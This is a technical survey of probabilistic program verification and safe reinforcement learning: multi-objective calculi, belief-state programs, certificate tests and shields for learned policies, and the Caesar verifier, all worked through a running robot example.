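The randomized policy meets the cap only on average over the coin flip. If the flip selects A, the chance of harm is 0.2, twice the cap. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the cap is for. It is reasonable for a large fleet of robots with a budget for breakdowns, but less reasonable for a single patient who learns the result of the flip.

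Whether a policy needs to randomize also depends on what the model's state includes. If the state contains a fair random bit that affects nothing else, a deterministic policy can take A when the bit is 1 and B when it is 0, and earn the same 0.5.

### Calculating with sets of values

Verscht and colleagues extend the backward calculation to several postexpectations at once. Calculating each value separately would be misleading because, in the example, the largest expected reward and the largest probability of avoiding harm are both 1, but no policy achieves both. Their calculus therefore works with sets of tuples instead of single numbers. A tuple is achievable if some policy gets at least the given value in every component.

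| Piece of program | Set before it runs |
|---|---|
| end of the program | the tuple of postexpectations and everything below it |
| x := E | the same set, with E in place of x |
| C1 with probability p, otherwise C2 | all sums p × a + (1 − p) × b, with a from the set of C1 and b from the set of C2 |
| guarded choice | all mixtures of points from the branches whose guard is true, and their limits |

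A gives the pair (1, 0.8) and B gives (0, 1), where the first component is expected reward and the second is the probability of no harm. The guarded choice adds the line segment between these points and everything below it. If the probability of harm can be at most 0.1, the second component must be at least 0.9, so the first can be at most 0.5.

The rule for choices includes limits because in some programs, such as the n/(n + 1) loop, policies approach a value that none of them attains. Verscht and colleagues call such values "almost achievable" and prove that the calculus yields exactly the achievable and almost achievable tuples.

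The calculus accepts only lower bounds, so a cap on the probability of harm has to be restated as a minimum probability of no harm. This also prevents an agent from satisfying the cap by running forever, because runs that never end count as 0. But the conversion does not work for a cost without an upper limit, such as a repair bill. Verscht and colleagues leave combinations of maximizing and minimizing for future work.

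Loops again need invariants, which are now sets. A superinvariant is a set that contains everything one more iteration can produce from it, and by Park induction it contains every achievable tuple. Subinvariants need extra conditions on termination, much as they do for single values. Another rule for lower bounds doesn't need these conditions, but it requires an infinite sequence of invariants, one for each number of iterations.

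Their casino example needs this last rule. In each round, a player either cashes out or gambles, winning one token with probability 2/3 and otherwise losing everything. The player wants both a long game and large winnings. Cashing out after three wins gives about 2.41 rounds and 0.89 tokens on average, and no policy has higher expected winnings. Gambling forever gives 3 rounds on average and no tokens. Infinitely many other policies are useful compromises between these two.

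### The robot at distance 5

The best compromises form the Pareto front, which consists of the combinations where no value can rise without another falling. For the robot, Verscht and colleagues trade the time left at the end against the probability of arriving. A breakdown on the last step still counts as an arrival in their version, so every policy on the front ends with a fast step. From distance 5, the front has three corners:

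| Route | Steps | Expected time left | Probability of arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | slow, slow, slow, fast | 1.29 | 0.857 |
| intermediate | fast, slow, fast | 2.64 | 0.665 |
| hasty | fast, fast, fast | 2.81 | 0.49 |

The intermediate route takes its risky step first. Reversing the first two steps would not change the probability of arriving, since both must succeed in either order. But a robot that fails early has used less of its time budget, so taking the risk first increases the expected time left. An objective that rewards unused time therefore favours early breakdowns over later ones, which a designer probably did not intend.

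Points between the corners require a coin toss. Verscht and colleagues use a mixed determinization, a program that picks one of several determinizations at random at the start, then follows it to the end. In their example, the program picks the cautious route with probability 0.4 and the intermediate route otherwise, which gives about 2.10 units of time left and a 0.742 chance of arriving. One random pick at the start is enough, because further coin tosses during the run add no new points.

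The gain from choosing between routes at random can be large. If the robot has to arrive with probability at least 0.75, the best deterministic policy is the cautious route, which leaves 1.29 units of time. Taking the cautious route with probability 0.442 and the intermediate route otherwise also meets the requirement and leaves 2.04 units. However, more than half of all runs then follow the intermediate route, which has only a 0.665 probability of arriving.

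### Finding the policies to mix

The set of achievable tuples does not specify the policies that achieve them. To find these policies, Verscht and colleagues combine the postexpectations into a single weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1. The guard-tightening construction then produces a deterministic policy for that sum. For the robot, weights of 1/10 for time and 9/10 for arrival lead to the cautious route, and weights of 1/3 and 2/3 lead to the intermediate one. The set-valued invariant already supplies the invariant needed for each choice of weights.

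Weights have to be chosen with some care, because equal weights give both the intermediate and hasty routes a score of 1.65, and the construction may return either. Other weights separate these two, but some programs have a corner that no weights can isolate. In one example, the corner (1, 1) is best only if all the weight is on the first component, and then (1, 0) scores just as well, so a policy with the best score may give up the second component entirely. Other corners arbitrarily close to the missing one can be found with suitable weights, provided that optimal policies exist for those weights. The n/(n + 1) loop shows that an optimal policy for a weighted sum may not exist.

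Neither problem arises if the program ends after finitely many iterations under every policy and all postexpectations are finite. Then only finitely many states are reachable from a given start, so the front has finitely many corners and each corner has suitable weights. Verscht and colleagues found the weights in their case studies by inspecting the geometry. Their method also handles only one initial state at a time. A coin chosen for distance 5 may not meet the same requirement at distance 6, whereas a single program from the original construction works for all distances.

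Verscht and colleagues verified all their theorems in Lean. They wrote the Lean proofs with help from a language model and found subtle edge cases in the process. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 proposed the invariant that describes the robot's front at every distance, and they then verified it in Lean.

### When the agent cannot see everything

All of these results assume that the agent knows the full state. If it doesn't, the tightened guards could test variables hidden from the agent, which is why the Monty Hall contestant had to commit before the program placed the prize. Committing early doesn't reduce the contestant's chance of winning, because switching wins with probability 2/3 whichever curtain the host opens.

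In other problems the agent needs to react to what it sees. Suppose it has to guess the result of a hidden fair coin toss and has a sensor that is right 95% of the time. It can win with probability 0.95 by guessing what the sensor reports. If it must commit before the sensor reading, that probability drops to 0.5. If the choice comes after the coin toss, the guards can depend on the coin's actual result, and the calculated probability is incorrectly 1.

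We can get this answer by reordering the program's random draws. The program first draws the sensor reading, then lets the agent guess, and then draws the coin, which agrees with the reading with probability 0.95. No guard on the guess can use the coin, because the coin has no value yet.

With repeated observations, this approach has to keep track of how likely each hidden state is, given everything the agent has observed. This probability distribution is the agent's belief state, and an MDP with hidden states is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Gürtler and Kaminski (2025), in *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments*, build belief states into a programming language called pBLIMP. It separates observable from unobservable variables, and ordinary conditions and assignments may use only the observable ones. A program can learn about the rest in two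 ways:

- "Observe" reveals the value of a hidden variable, such as a test result. The program branches over all possible values and updates the belief state in each branch.
- "Infer" chooses a branch according to how probable a hidden condition is under the current belief state.

In their main example, a patient has a disease with probability 0.9. Each round of treatment cures it with probability 0.25 and is followed by a test that is right 95% of the time. Treatment continues until the probability that the patient is still sick is at most q. After one round and a negative test, this probability is about 0.099. After two rounds, with a positive test and then a negative one, it is about 0.125. With q = 0.1, the patient is discharged after the negative test in the first case but needs more treatment in the second. A policy based on the belief state can distinguish these cases, but one based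 only on the latest test cannot.

Gürtler and Kaminski define a weakest-preexpectation calculus for pBLIMP in which postexpectations are functions of the belief state. An invariant that equals q during treatment and, once the patient is discharged, equals the probability that the patient is sick shows that the program discharges a sick patient with probability at most q. This bound covers every possible sequence of test results. It relies on a theorem that the belief state is accurate, meaning that among runs that end with a given belief state, each hidden state occurs with the probability that the belief state assigns to it.

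### Choosing actions from beliefs

pBLIMP has no nondeterministic choice, so its calculus can check a controller but not pick one. Adding choices to a language with observations requires care. Many probabilistic languages handle an observation by discarding all runs that disagree with it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Gürtler and Kaminski (2026), in *noDice*, show why the best action in one part of such a program may be wrong for the whole.

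In their example, a fair coin leads either to a branch that succeeds with probability 0.75 or to a choice between two options. The first option keeps half of its runs and succeeds in half of those. The second keeps 5% of its runs and succeeds in 5% of those. The first is better on its own, but in the whole program it gives a success probability of 0.667 among the kept runs, compared with 0.717 for the second. The second gives a higher probability because it discards most of the runs that would have lowered the average. Olmedo and colleagues showed in 2018 that no calculus that works through a program piece by piece can combine choices with observations that discard runs in this way. noDice instead translates the whole program into one MDP before looking for the best choices, and it accepts only programs without loops.

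Observation in pBLIMP keeps all runs, so this obstacle does not rule out choosing actions from beliefs. In the patient example, the original method of Batz and colleagues can even derive the controller. An ordinary program variable b holds the probability of sickness. Treatment multiplies b by 0.75, and the test result then raises or lowers it by Bayes' rule. The probability of each result depends on b, which pGCL allows. In every round, the agent chooses whether to treat or discharge the patient, and the harm at discharge is b.

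One superinvariant is q during treatment and b after discharge. Treating then has the value q and discharging has the value b, so the tightened guards are q ≤ b for treating and b ≤ q for discharging. This is the rule that Gürtler and Kaminski wrote into their program by hand, except at the tie b = q. The resulting policy is memoryless and deterministic, although b depends on the entire history of tests. An agent that acts on a long history fits this pattern only if the program's variables summarize what matters in that history. A single number is enough for one hidden yes-or-no fact, but an exact belief state for 20 such facts can require more than a million numbers.

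## Can the same calculation check a policy that was learned?

A trained agent already has a policy by the time anyone asks whether that policy is safe. The backward calculation can answer three different questions about safety, and the answer to one may not help answer the others.

### Every policy, some policy or this policy

Take the robot again, 5 units from its goal, with a cap of 0.4 on the probability of failure.

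| Question | Calculation | Failure probability from distance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Is every policy safe? | angelic upper bound on harm | up to 0.657, so no |
| Is some policy safe? | demonic upper bound on harm, then tighter guards | 0.226, so yes |
| Is this policy safe? | upper bound for the program with this policy's choices written in | depends on the policy |

The angelic bound is the most convenient when it is low enough, because it holds for any policy, including an uninspected neural network. From distance 2, the robot's worst policy is a slow step followed by a fast one, which fails with probability 0.335, so a robot that starts there meets the cap whatever it has learned. From distance 5, the worst policy takes three fast steps and fails with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 0.657. In most realistic models, some available sequence of actions is almost certain to fail, so the angelic bound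 is close to 1.

The demonic bound shows that the task is feasible and leads to a safe policy, which in this example is to always go slowly, but a trained robot may follow a different policy.

In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) turn these two bounds into checks for finite MDPs. Each check uses a list with one number per state, and unsafe states have the number 1. For every other state, the first check takes the smallest expected number at the next state over the available actions. If this value never exceeds the state's own number, the list gives an upper bound on the harm of the best policy. The same check with the largest expected number gives an upper bound for every policy. They proved both rules in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

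To ask about one particular policy, we write its choices into the guards. For a robot that goes slowly until it is 2 units from the goal and then takes a fast step, the choice in the loop becomes:

```
if  d ≤ 2 → { fast step }
 □  d > 2 → { slow step }
```

The new loop leaves no choice open, so it is a determinization, and any superinvariant of it bounds this policy's harm. Writing the guards is easy for a small table but infeasible for a large network. We can still run the network on a given state to see which action it takes.

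### A one-step test

Let I be a demonic superinvariant whose value at the start is at most the cap. An action passes in a state if the expected value of I after the action is at most its current value. A policy passes if it takes only passing actions in every state it can reach from the start.

This is more permissive than the tightened guards, which keep only the branches with the smallest value. It also has to cover more kinds of policy, since a trained agent may randomize or use its history. Batz and colleagues state their theorem only for determinizations, and the following extension is not in their paper, although its steps are all standard.

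Suppose that a policy chooses at random among passing actions, with probabilities that may depend on everything that has happened so far. After any particular history, each of these actions has an expected next value of at most I now, so their weighted average is also at most I now. Averaging over all histories then shows that the expected value of I does not rise from one step to the next, if finished runs simply stay where they are. After n steps it is still at most the value at the start. In final states I is at least as large as the harm, and elsewhere it is never negative. Therefore:

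```
expected harm from runs that finish within n steps
      ≤  expected value of I after n steps
      ≤  I at the start
```

As n grows, the first line approaches the policy's total expected harm, so that total is also at most I at the start. Like Park induction, the argument needs no proof of termination. A step here is one pass through the loop. If the loop body contains several choices, the backward pass gives a value for each point inside the body, and the test compares those values.

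Reinforcement learning researchers were already using the same kind of inequality. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) took it from control theory, where a Lyapunov function tracks a quantity, such as energy, that a system keeps losing. The initial value of their function L must be at or below a cap on total cost. They prove that a policy meets this cap if, in every state, the immediate cost plus the expected next value of L is at most the current value of L. Their result covers memoryless policies, including randomized ones, and assumes a fixed limit on the length of a run.

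Their condition applies to the average over a policy's actions, which is a little looser than requiring each action to pass. Suppose I is 0.2 at distance 2 and 0.05 at distance 1. From distance 2, a slow step has the value 0.0975 and passes, while a fast step has the value 0.3 and fails. A policy that chooses each with probability 1/2 has the value 0.19875, so it passes. The proof above also works for this version.

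### A robot that hurries at the end

Suppose a robot has trained on Verscht and colleagues' arrival objective, which doesn't count breakdowns at the finish line. It has learned the best policy for that objective, which is to take slow steps until distance 2 and then a fast one. Its owner does count those breakdowns and wants to know whether the policy meets the cap of 0.4 from distance 5.

As I we can use the policy's own failure probabilities, with 1 for a failed robot and 0 for one that has arrived.

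| Distance | Learned action | Expected next value of I | I now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | fast | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | slow | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335 | 0.335 |
| 4 | slow | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.335 = 0.36825 | 0.36825 |
| 5 | slow | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.36825 ≈ 0.39984 | 0.39984 |

The expected next value equals the current one in every row, and the value at the start is just below 0.4. The policy passes.

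If one entry of the policy is changed so that the robot takes a fast step at distance 5, the expected next value there is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.335 = 0.5345. This is above 0.39984, so the test rejects the policy. In this case the rejection is right, because the robot follows the old policy after the first step, which makes 0.5345 its true probability of failure. Trial runs from distance 4 or less would never reveal the difference, because the two policies agree there.

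### A failed test proves nothing

The original learned policy would fail the test if we used 1 − 0.95^d, the tightest superinvariant for this program, even though we have just shown that the policy is safe. At distance 2, the fast step's value is 0.3, which exceeds the superinvariant's value of 0.0975.

The reason is that 1 − 0.95^d is the smallest failure probability any policy can achieve. An action passes only if it keeps the expected value at that minimum, so it must be one of the best actions in its state. This makes the tightest invariant ideal for deriving a policy but the worst choice for checking an existing one. Passing with any valid invariant proves that a policy is safe, while failing may only mean that we need a different invariant.

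A safe memoryless policy always has a suitable invariant, namely its expected harm from each state. Approximate values can fail, though. Rounding the robot's four numbers to 0.30, 0.34, 0.37 and 0.40 lowers none of them, but the policy no longer passes, because at distance 4 the expected next value is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.34 = 0.373 and I is only 0.37. Each number has to be high enough to allow for the error in the number before it.

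Chow and colleagues have a way to build an invariant with some slack. They start with a baseline policy that is known to be safe, take its expected cost, and add an artificial cost in some states until the value at the start reaches the cap. The robot's slow policy fails with probability 0.226, so there is about 0.174 to distribute. If the whole artificial cost goes to distance 1, the invariant has these values:

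| Distance | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.4 | 0.3684 | 0.3352 | 0.3002 | 0.2634 |

A fast step now passes only at distance 2, with 0.3 against 0.3002, so the learned policy passes. If every step instead carries the same artificial cost, the invariant still starts at 0.4, but it is only 0.172 at distance 2, and no fast step passes. Chow and colleagues use a linear program to maximize the total artificial cost, hoping that the resulting set of policies includes a good one.

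No single invariant with a value of at most 0.4 at the start passes every safe policy. The robot can plan 13 routes from distance 5, and five of them meet the cap: five slow steps, or three slow steps and one fast step in any order. Suppose such an invariant passed both the route that begins with its fast step and the route that ends with it. It would then pass a fast step at distances 5 and 2 and a slow step at distance 3, so it would also pass a policy that takes all three. That policy fails with probability 0.5345, but an invariant with this starting value can only pass policies that fail with probability at most 0.4.

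### Testing after and during training

The simplest use is to freeze the policy after training and test it once. A pass guarantees that, in the model, this policy's expected harm from the tested start is at most I. Further training voids the result, since changing a single action raised the robot's risk from 0.39984 to 0.5345. The test must cover every reachable state, because checking a sample doesn't prove anything about the rest.

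The invariant can come from any source, because the test would expose a bad one. Training can supply a candidate, since many learning methods estimate a value function, which gives the reward the agent can expect from each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that, with suitably designed rewards, a constant minus this function is a valid certificate for the policy. In the simplest case, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step once it is where it should be, with later rewards discounted. Its expected reward then rises as it gets closer, so the constant minus that reward falls. The theorem covers only requirements that the policy meets with probability 1, so it would not apply to the robot's cap of 0.4. The paper's experiments used finite grid worlds.

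Testing during training also protects the training runs. Chow and colleagues begin with a safe baseline, choose the next policy only from those that qualify under L, then compute a new L for that policy and repeat. If the model is known and the calculations are exact, every policy in the sequence meets the cap. The cap applies to each run separately, so the harm adds up over training. A robot that trains for 1,000 runs under a cap of 0.4 may fail 400 times on average.

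The guarantee is weaker for neural policies. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) adjust either the network's parameters or its chosen action to the nearest point that satisfies a linear approximation of the condition. They describe the result as "near-constraint satisfaction".

### Filtering actions at run time

The test can also run alongside the agent. Before each action, a filter computes the expected next value of I. If the expected value is above the current value, the filter replaces the action with one that passes. A demonic superinvariant guarantees that every state has such an action. Reinforcement learning researchers call this filter a shield.

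The proof of the one-step test then covers the agent and the filter together. The expected harm is at most the value of I at the start whatever the agent does, even if it explores at random or changes its policy halfway through a run. The agent's own policy remains uncertified and may be unsafe without the filter. A tight invariant can also leave the agent little choice of action. With 1 − 0.95^d, for example, the filter makes every robot always go slowly.

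*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that tolerate some risk. Many later shields judge each action without an invariant, which loses the guarantee. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a shield that permits an action if the safest possible continuation keeps the risk at or below a threshold. As the paper points out, this shield ignores the risk the agent has already taken. With a threshold of 0.4, it never stops our robot, because a fast step followed by slow steps fails with probability 0.39984 at distance 5 and with lower probability at shorter distances. The shield therefore permits three fast steps in a row, which fail with probability 0.657.

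Another common design, the δ-shield, permits an action if the smallest achievable risk in the current state is at least δ times the risk of taking that action and then continuing as safely as possible. With δ = 0.4, the robot may take fast steps at distances 5 and 3, and fails with probability 0.5345. With δ = 0.5, its failure probability stays below 0.4. Both settings block the safe policy that hurries at distance 2. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, note that δ-shields do not guarantee a safety bound and that δ is hard to tune.

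### Carrying a risk budget

A filter can be both safe and less restrictive if it keeps track of the risk already taken. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) add a risk budget to the state, which is the largest probability of harm still allowed. With every action, the agent also assigns a budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current budget. Each next state's budget must also be at least that state's value under a demonic superinvariant, so that the agent can always continue.

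For the robot we can use 1 − 0.95^d as this minimum and start with a budget of 0.4. Failure always needs a budget of 1. Three slow steps reduce the largest possible remaining budget to (0.4 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.3684, then 0.3352 and finally 0.3002, which is enough for a fast step at distance 2. If the robot takes its fast step first, it arrives at distance 3 with a budget of at most (0.4 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.1429. This is just above the minimum of 0.1426, so the filter allows only slow steps from then on. The filter uses the same invariant that rejected the learned policy earlier, but it permits either route and blocks taking both fast steps, which would fail with probability 0.5345.

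This is the one-step test again, applied to the enlarged state with the budget as I. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in the enlarged model meets the original cap and that, if the minimum is exact, the best policy in the enlarged model is as good as the best safe policy in the original. Computing the invariant requires only the part of the model that matters for safety. In their Pac-Man experiment, they could ignore the coins and compute it from the positions and directions of the player and the ghost, which still left more than 100,000 states.

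The agent must report how it divides its budget, and a filter that sees only actions cannot always do as well. Heck and colleagues prove this with a small example. A fair coin sends the agent left or right, and on either side it can choose a harmless action or one that is certain to cause harm. The probability of harm is capped at 0.5. Choosing the harmful action on only one side stays within the cap, but choosing it on both sides causes harm with probability 1. If the agent goes left and chooses the harmful action, whether the filter should block it depends on what the agent would have done on the right, which the filter cannot see. For every cap strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no filter makes all policies safe and also leaves every safe policy alone. With a cap of 0, a filter can do both by blocking every action that adds any risk.

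Heck and colleagues describe two simple compromises. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have taken the safest actions on every path that did not occur, and in the example it permits harm on both sides. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those paths and permits harm on neither side. The pessimistic shield keeps every policy within the cap, but in their experiments it permitted no more actions than a shield built for a cap of 0.

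Some safe shields between these two could not permit anything more without breaking the cap. One permits harm only on the left and another only on the right, so somebody has to choose between them. Heck and colleagues choose using records of what the agent tried to do. They add one permission at a time, compute the harm of the worst policy that the shield would now allow, and keep the permission only if the result is within the cap. The new shield has to wait for the next run. If it took effect immediately, the agent could gain permission to cause harm on whichever side it had gone to. It would then cause harm with probability 1, even though each shield is safe by itself.

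## Who supplies the loop invariants, and what can software check?

Every guarantee so far depends on a function I whose expected value does not rise from one step to the next. The original construction takes I as given, and the tests and filters for learned policies need one too. A short calculation was enough to find I for the robot, but larger programs need software. Checking a candidate is much easier than finding one, although no algorithm can do either in every case.

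### What no algorithm can decide

When halting counts as harm, a program without coin flips causes harm with probability 1 if it halts and 0 if it runs forever. An algorithm that could always decide whether the probability of harm is at most 1/2 would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

*Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false upper bound can always be refuted by unrolling the loop finitely many times, because unrolling approaches the true harm from below. A true upper bound may remain unproven however many times the loop is unrolled.

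Termination with probability 1, which many lower bounds need, is harder still. If 1% of runs are still going after a million steps, they may all finish later or run forever, so unrolling the loop neither proves nor disproves termination. *Caesar* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "even more undecidable" than the halting problem. An algorithm that could look up the answer to every halting question still could not solve it.

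Once somebody proposes a candidate I, software still has to check one inequality over all states. This can also be undecidable, because no general procedure can decide inequalities that multiply whole-number variables together. The check always gives an answer, though, if the program and I are linear, meaning they only add variables and multiply them by constants. The robot's cap of 0.05 × d is linear, but its exact failure probability, 1 − 0.95^d, is not, because d is in the exponent.

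### From a bound to a formula

Caesar is an open-source verifier for probabilistic programs. Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2023) introduced it and its input language, HeyVL, in *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs*. HeyVL can express programs, claims about them and proof rules, so researchers can add a new proof rule without changing the verifier.

A HeyVL procedure states a postexpectation ("post") and a claimed bound on its expected value ("pre"). The keyword `proc` asks for a lower bound and `coproc` for an upper one. In slightly simplified notation, the robot with its linear cap looks like this:

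```
coproc robot(start) -> (f)
  pre   0.05 × start
  post  [f = 1]
{
  d := start;  f := 0;
  @invariant( 1 if f = 1, otherwise 0.05 × d )
  while (f = 0 and d > 0) {
      if (⊓) { fast step } else { slow step }
  }
}
```

The symbol ⊓ marks a demonic choice and ⊔ an angelic one. Caesar carries out the backward pass and sends the resulting inequality to Z3, an SMT solver. Such solvers decide logical formulas that contain arithmetic. Z3 searches for a state that violates the inequality, which for a working robot means a whole number d with

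```
d ≥ 1   and   0.0475d + 0.0025 > 0.05d   and   (value of a fast step) > 0.05d
```

The middle condition holds only for d below 1, so no such number exists and the invariant passes. To check whether every policy meets the cap, we replace ⊓ with ⊔, which changes the last "and" to "or". Then d = 2 is a counterexample, because a fast step has the value 0.3 there and the cap is 0.1.

For the exact bound, the user has to define the power function with the axioms pow(0) = 1 and pow(n + 1) = 0.95 × pow(n). The value of a slow step is at most 1 − pow(d) if pow(d) ≤ 0.95 × pow(d − 1), and this inequality follows from one use of the second axiom. Unfolding such definitions finitely many times was often enough for the benchmark programs too, which is why Z3 could handle their exponentials and harmonic numbers (sums of the form 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). When Z3 can neither prove the inequality nor find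 a counterexample, Caesar returns "unknown".

### How a loop rule becomes code

HeyVL's core has no loops. Caesar replaces each loop by a few statements that apply a proof rule, and the rest of the program then uses the value that those statements produce. For upper bounds, the statements work as follows, where v is the value of everything that comes after:

| Statement | Value before it |
|---|---|
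| coassert I | the larger of I and v |
| coassume I | 0 if v ≤ I, otherwise v |
| cohavoc x | the largest v over all values of x |
| covalidate | 0 if v = 0, otherwise infinity |

Park induction, the rule that makes a superinvariant an upper bound, becomes:

```
coassert I
cohavoc (all program variables)
covalidate
coassume I
if (loop guard) { body, with I as its postexpectation } else { }
```

The calculation starts at the last line, which has the value Φ(I) from the definition of a superinvariant. The coassume line turns this into 0 in every state where Φ(I) ≤ I, and covalidate turns every nonzero value into infinity. The cohavoc line takes the largest result over all states, so one bad state makes it infinite. The whole block therefore has the value I if I is a superinvariant. Otherwise its value is infinity, which is a useless bound but still a correct one.

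Verifiers for ordinary programs have no counterpart to covalidate, and a verifier that copies their rules without it can accept false claims. Schröer and colleagues show this for procedure calls, using validate, the version for lower bounds. In their example, one procedure flips a fair coin and aborts on one of the outcomes, so the expected value of 2x afterwards equals the initial value of x. Another procedure calls it and claims that the expected value of x afterwards is at least its initial value, although it is actually half that. The verifier accepts this claim under the usual encoding of the call but rejects it when validate is added.

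### Invariants that need more than one iteration

A true bound can still fail the one-iteration check. Rounding the learned robot's failure probabilities to 0.30, 0.34, 0.37 and 0.40 had this effect. A rule called k-induction can prove many such bounds. Starting from I, it applies Φ to the current function and keeps the smaller of the result and I in each state, doing this k − 1 times in total. The bound holds if one more application of Φ gives at most I everywhere.

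| Distance | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rounded I | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| after one round | 0.30 | 0.335 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| after two rounds | 0.30 | 0.335 | 0.36825 | 0.40 |

At distance 5, one more application gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.36825, or about 0.39984, which is below 0.40. The other distances also pass, so k = 3 is enough.

To derive a policy from a bound that passes only k-induction, we should tighten the guards with the function in the last row. Each round never raises the function. If the final check succeeds, another round would give Φ of the last row, so the last row is an ordinary superinvariant. The rounded I is not an ordinary superinvariant, and the theorem about tightened guards does not cover it.

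A larger k makes the formula longer. In 2023, Schröer and colleagues ran Caesar on 41 verification tasks of 19 to 270 lines, including communication protocols, randomized algorithms and random walks. Caesar took 0.2 seconds on average and 2.3 seconds at most, except on a file-transfer protocol with k = 23, which exceeded the 10-second limit. The formula for that protocol grows exponentially with k. These times cover only the checking, since people had already supplied the invariants.

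### What the 2026 version adds

The 2026 tool paper has no new benchmark times. Schröer and colleagues explain that the field lacks a stable set of benchmarks and that performance depends heavily on the program and the proof rule. They report that the tool now has more built-in loop rules, handles quantified formulas better, has an editor extension, and warns about unsound combinations of rules.

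The warnings address the mistake in the waiting-robot example, where a subinvariant "proved" that a robot would certainly arrive while standing still. Caesar classifies each loop rule by whether its result lies above or below the loop's true value. Park induction gives a result above the true value, so it can prove an upper bound on expected harm but not a lower bound on the chance of success. If a user applies it to a lower-bound claim, Caesar marks this as unsound. Unrolling gives a result below the true value. It can refute an upper bound, because any counterexample it produces also applies to the original program.

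Caesar no longer needs invariants for programs with finitely many states. It ignores the loop rules, translates the program into an MDP and passes it to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which computes the values by working through the states. Covering a whole family of programs still takes a deductive proof. In the paper's opening example, a protocol sends a number of packets and tries each one up to maxTries times, with a 1% chance of losing each attempt. A single proof shows that the probability of failure is at most 1 − (1 − 0.01^maxTries)^packets for every number of packets and tries.

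### Finding out why a proof failed

One bad run explains a failed proof for an ordinary program, but a probabilistic bound can fail even when no single run's probability exceeds it. Schröer, Haase and Katoen (2025), in *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing*, give the example of a program that uses two fair coin flips to build a number from 0 to 3, with the claim that the result is at least 2 with probability at most 1/3. Two runs produce such a result, each with probability 1/4, so it takes both to refute the claim.

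Their method, slicing, deletes statements from the translated program and looks for a smaller program that still fails. It deletes statements that impose proof obligations, and removing an obligation can only make a proof easier. Any failure that remains is therefore a failure of the original program, and the obligations left in the smallest failing slice are the ones to report. For a loop with an invariant there are three possible messages, which the robot can illustrate:

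- The stated bound is too low for the invariant, as when the user claims 0.04 × start but supplies 0.05 × d.
- The invariant is not inductive. With 0.04 × d, both steps from distance 1 have values above 0.04.
- The invariant does not match the postexpectation at the end, for instance because it assigns 0 to a failed robot.

Slicing also helps when a proof succeeds for the wrong reason. One of the paper's programs is supposed to pick each of n items in a stream with equal probability. It contains a bug but still satisfies the specification, which only requires that each item is picked with probability at most 1/n. Caesar can report that the proof would still succeed if the loop were replaced with an if statement, a sign that the specification is too weak. A safety bound on a policy can be equally uninformative if the program never reaches the dangerous part.

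On 16 failing programs, the search for a slice usually took less than 20 milliseconds, and in ten cases the first slice it found was as small as possible. On 30 programs that verified, the fastest method never took more than 105 milliseconds but deleted nothing in 13 cases. The most thorough method found the smallest slices but sometimes hit the 30-second limit. Slicing does not help when Z3 returns "unknown", because the error search needs a definite counterexample.

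### Searching for an invariant by guessing

Batz, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Program Verification via Inductive Synthesis of Inductive Invariants*, automate the search itself. The user supplies a program and a bound, and the software alternates between guessing an invariant and checking it. Their running example sends 8 million packets over a channel that loses each attempt with probability 0.001. Ten losses in a row make the whole transmission fail. The first guess has a fixed shape, or template, with three unknown numbers:

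```
α × sent + β × fail + γ     while the transmission is running
1                           after ten losses in a row
0                           after complete success
```

The search starts with α = β = γ = 0. A checker finds that this guess is too low for the last packet after nine losses, where the next attempt fails with probability 0.001 but the guess gives 0. Inserting that state into the template gives the constraint 0.001 ≤ 7,999,999α + 9β + γ. The next guess must satisfy all constraints collected so far, and linear programming can find one because the constraints are linear in α, β and γ. After six constraints, the search finds an invariant that proves the failure probability is at most 0.9.

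This bound is very loose. A packet is lost ten times in a row with probability 10⁻³⁰, so the true failure probability is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. But no choice of α, β and γ proves even a bound of 0.8. When no choice works, the software splits the state space into more regions, each with its own linear formula. It used an invariant with eight pieces to prove a bound of 0.05 for all versions of the protocol with up to 8 million packets and at least five tries per packet.

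Tighter bounds need more pieces and much more time. The table shows three increasingly strict bounds for one benchmark with about 10¹² states:

| Bound | Pieces in the invariant | Counterexamples used | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| loosest | 3 | 7 | under 1 second |
| tighter | 5 | 60 | 3 seconds |
| tightest | 23 | 470 | 2,465 seconds |

Storm could not solve any of the three within two hours and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a grid with a million states, however, Storm succeeded and the search found no invariant. A program with finitely many states always has a piecewise linear invariant, because each state can have its own piece, but that invariant may be far too large to find. Programs with infinitely many states may have no such invariant.

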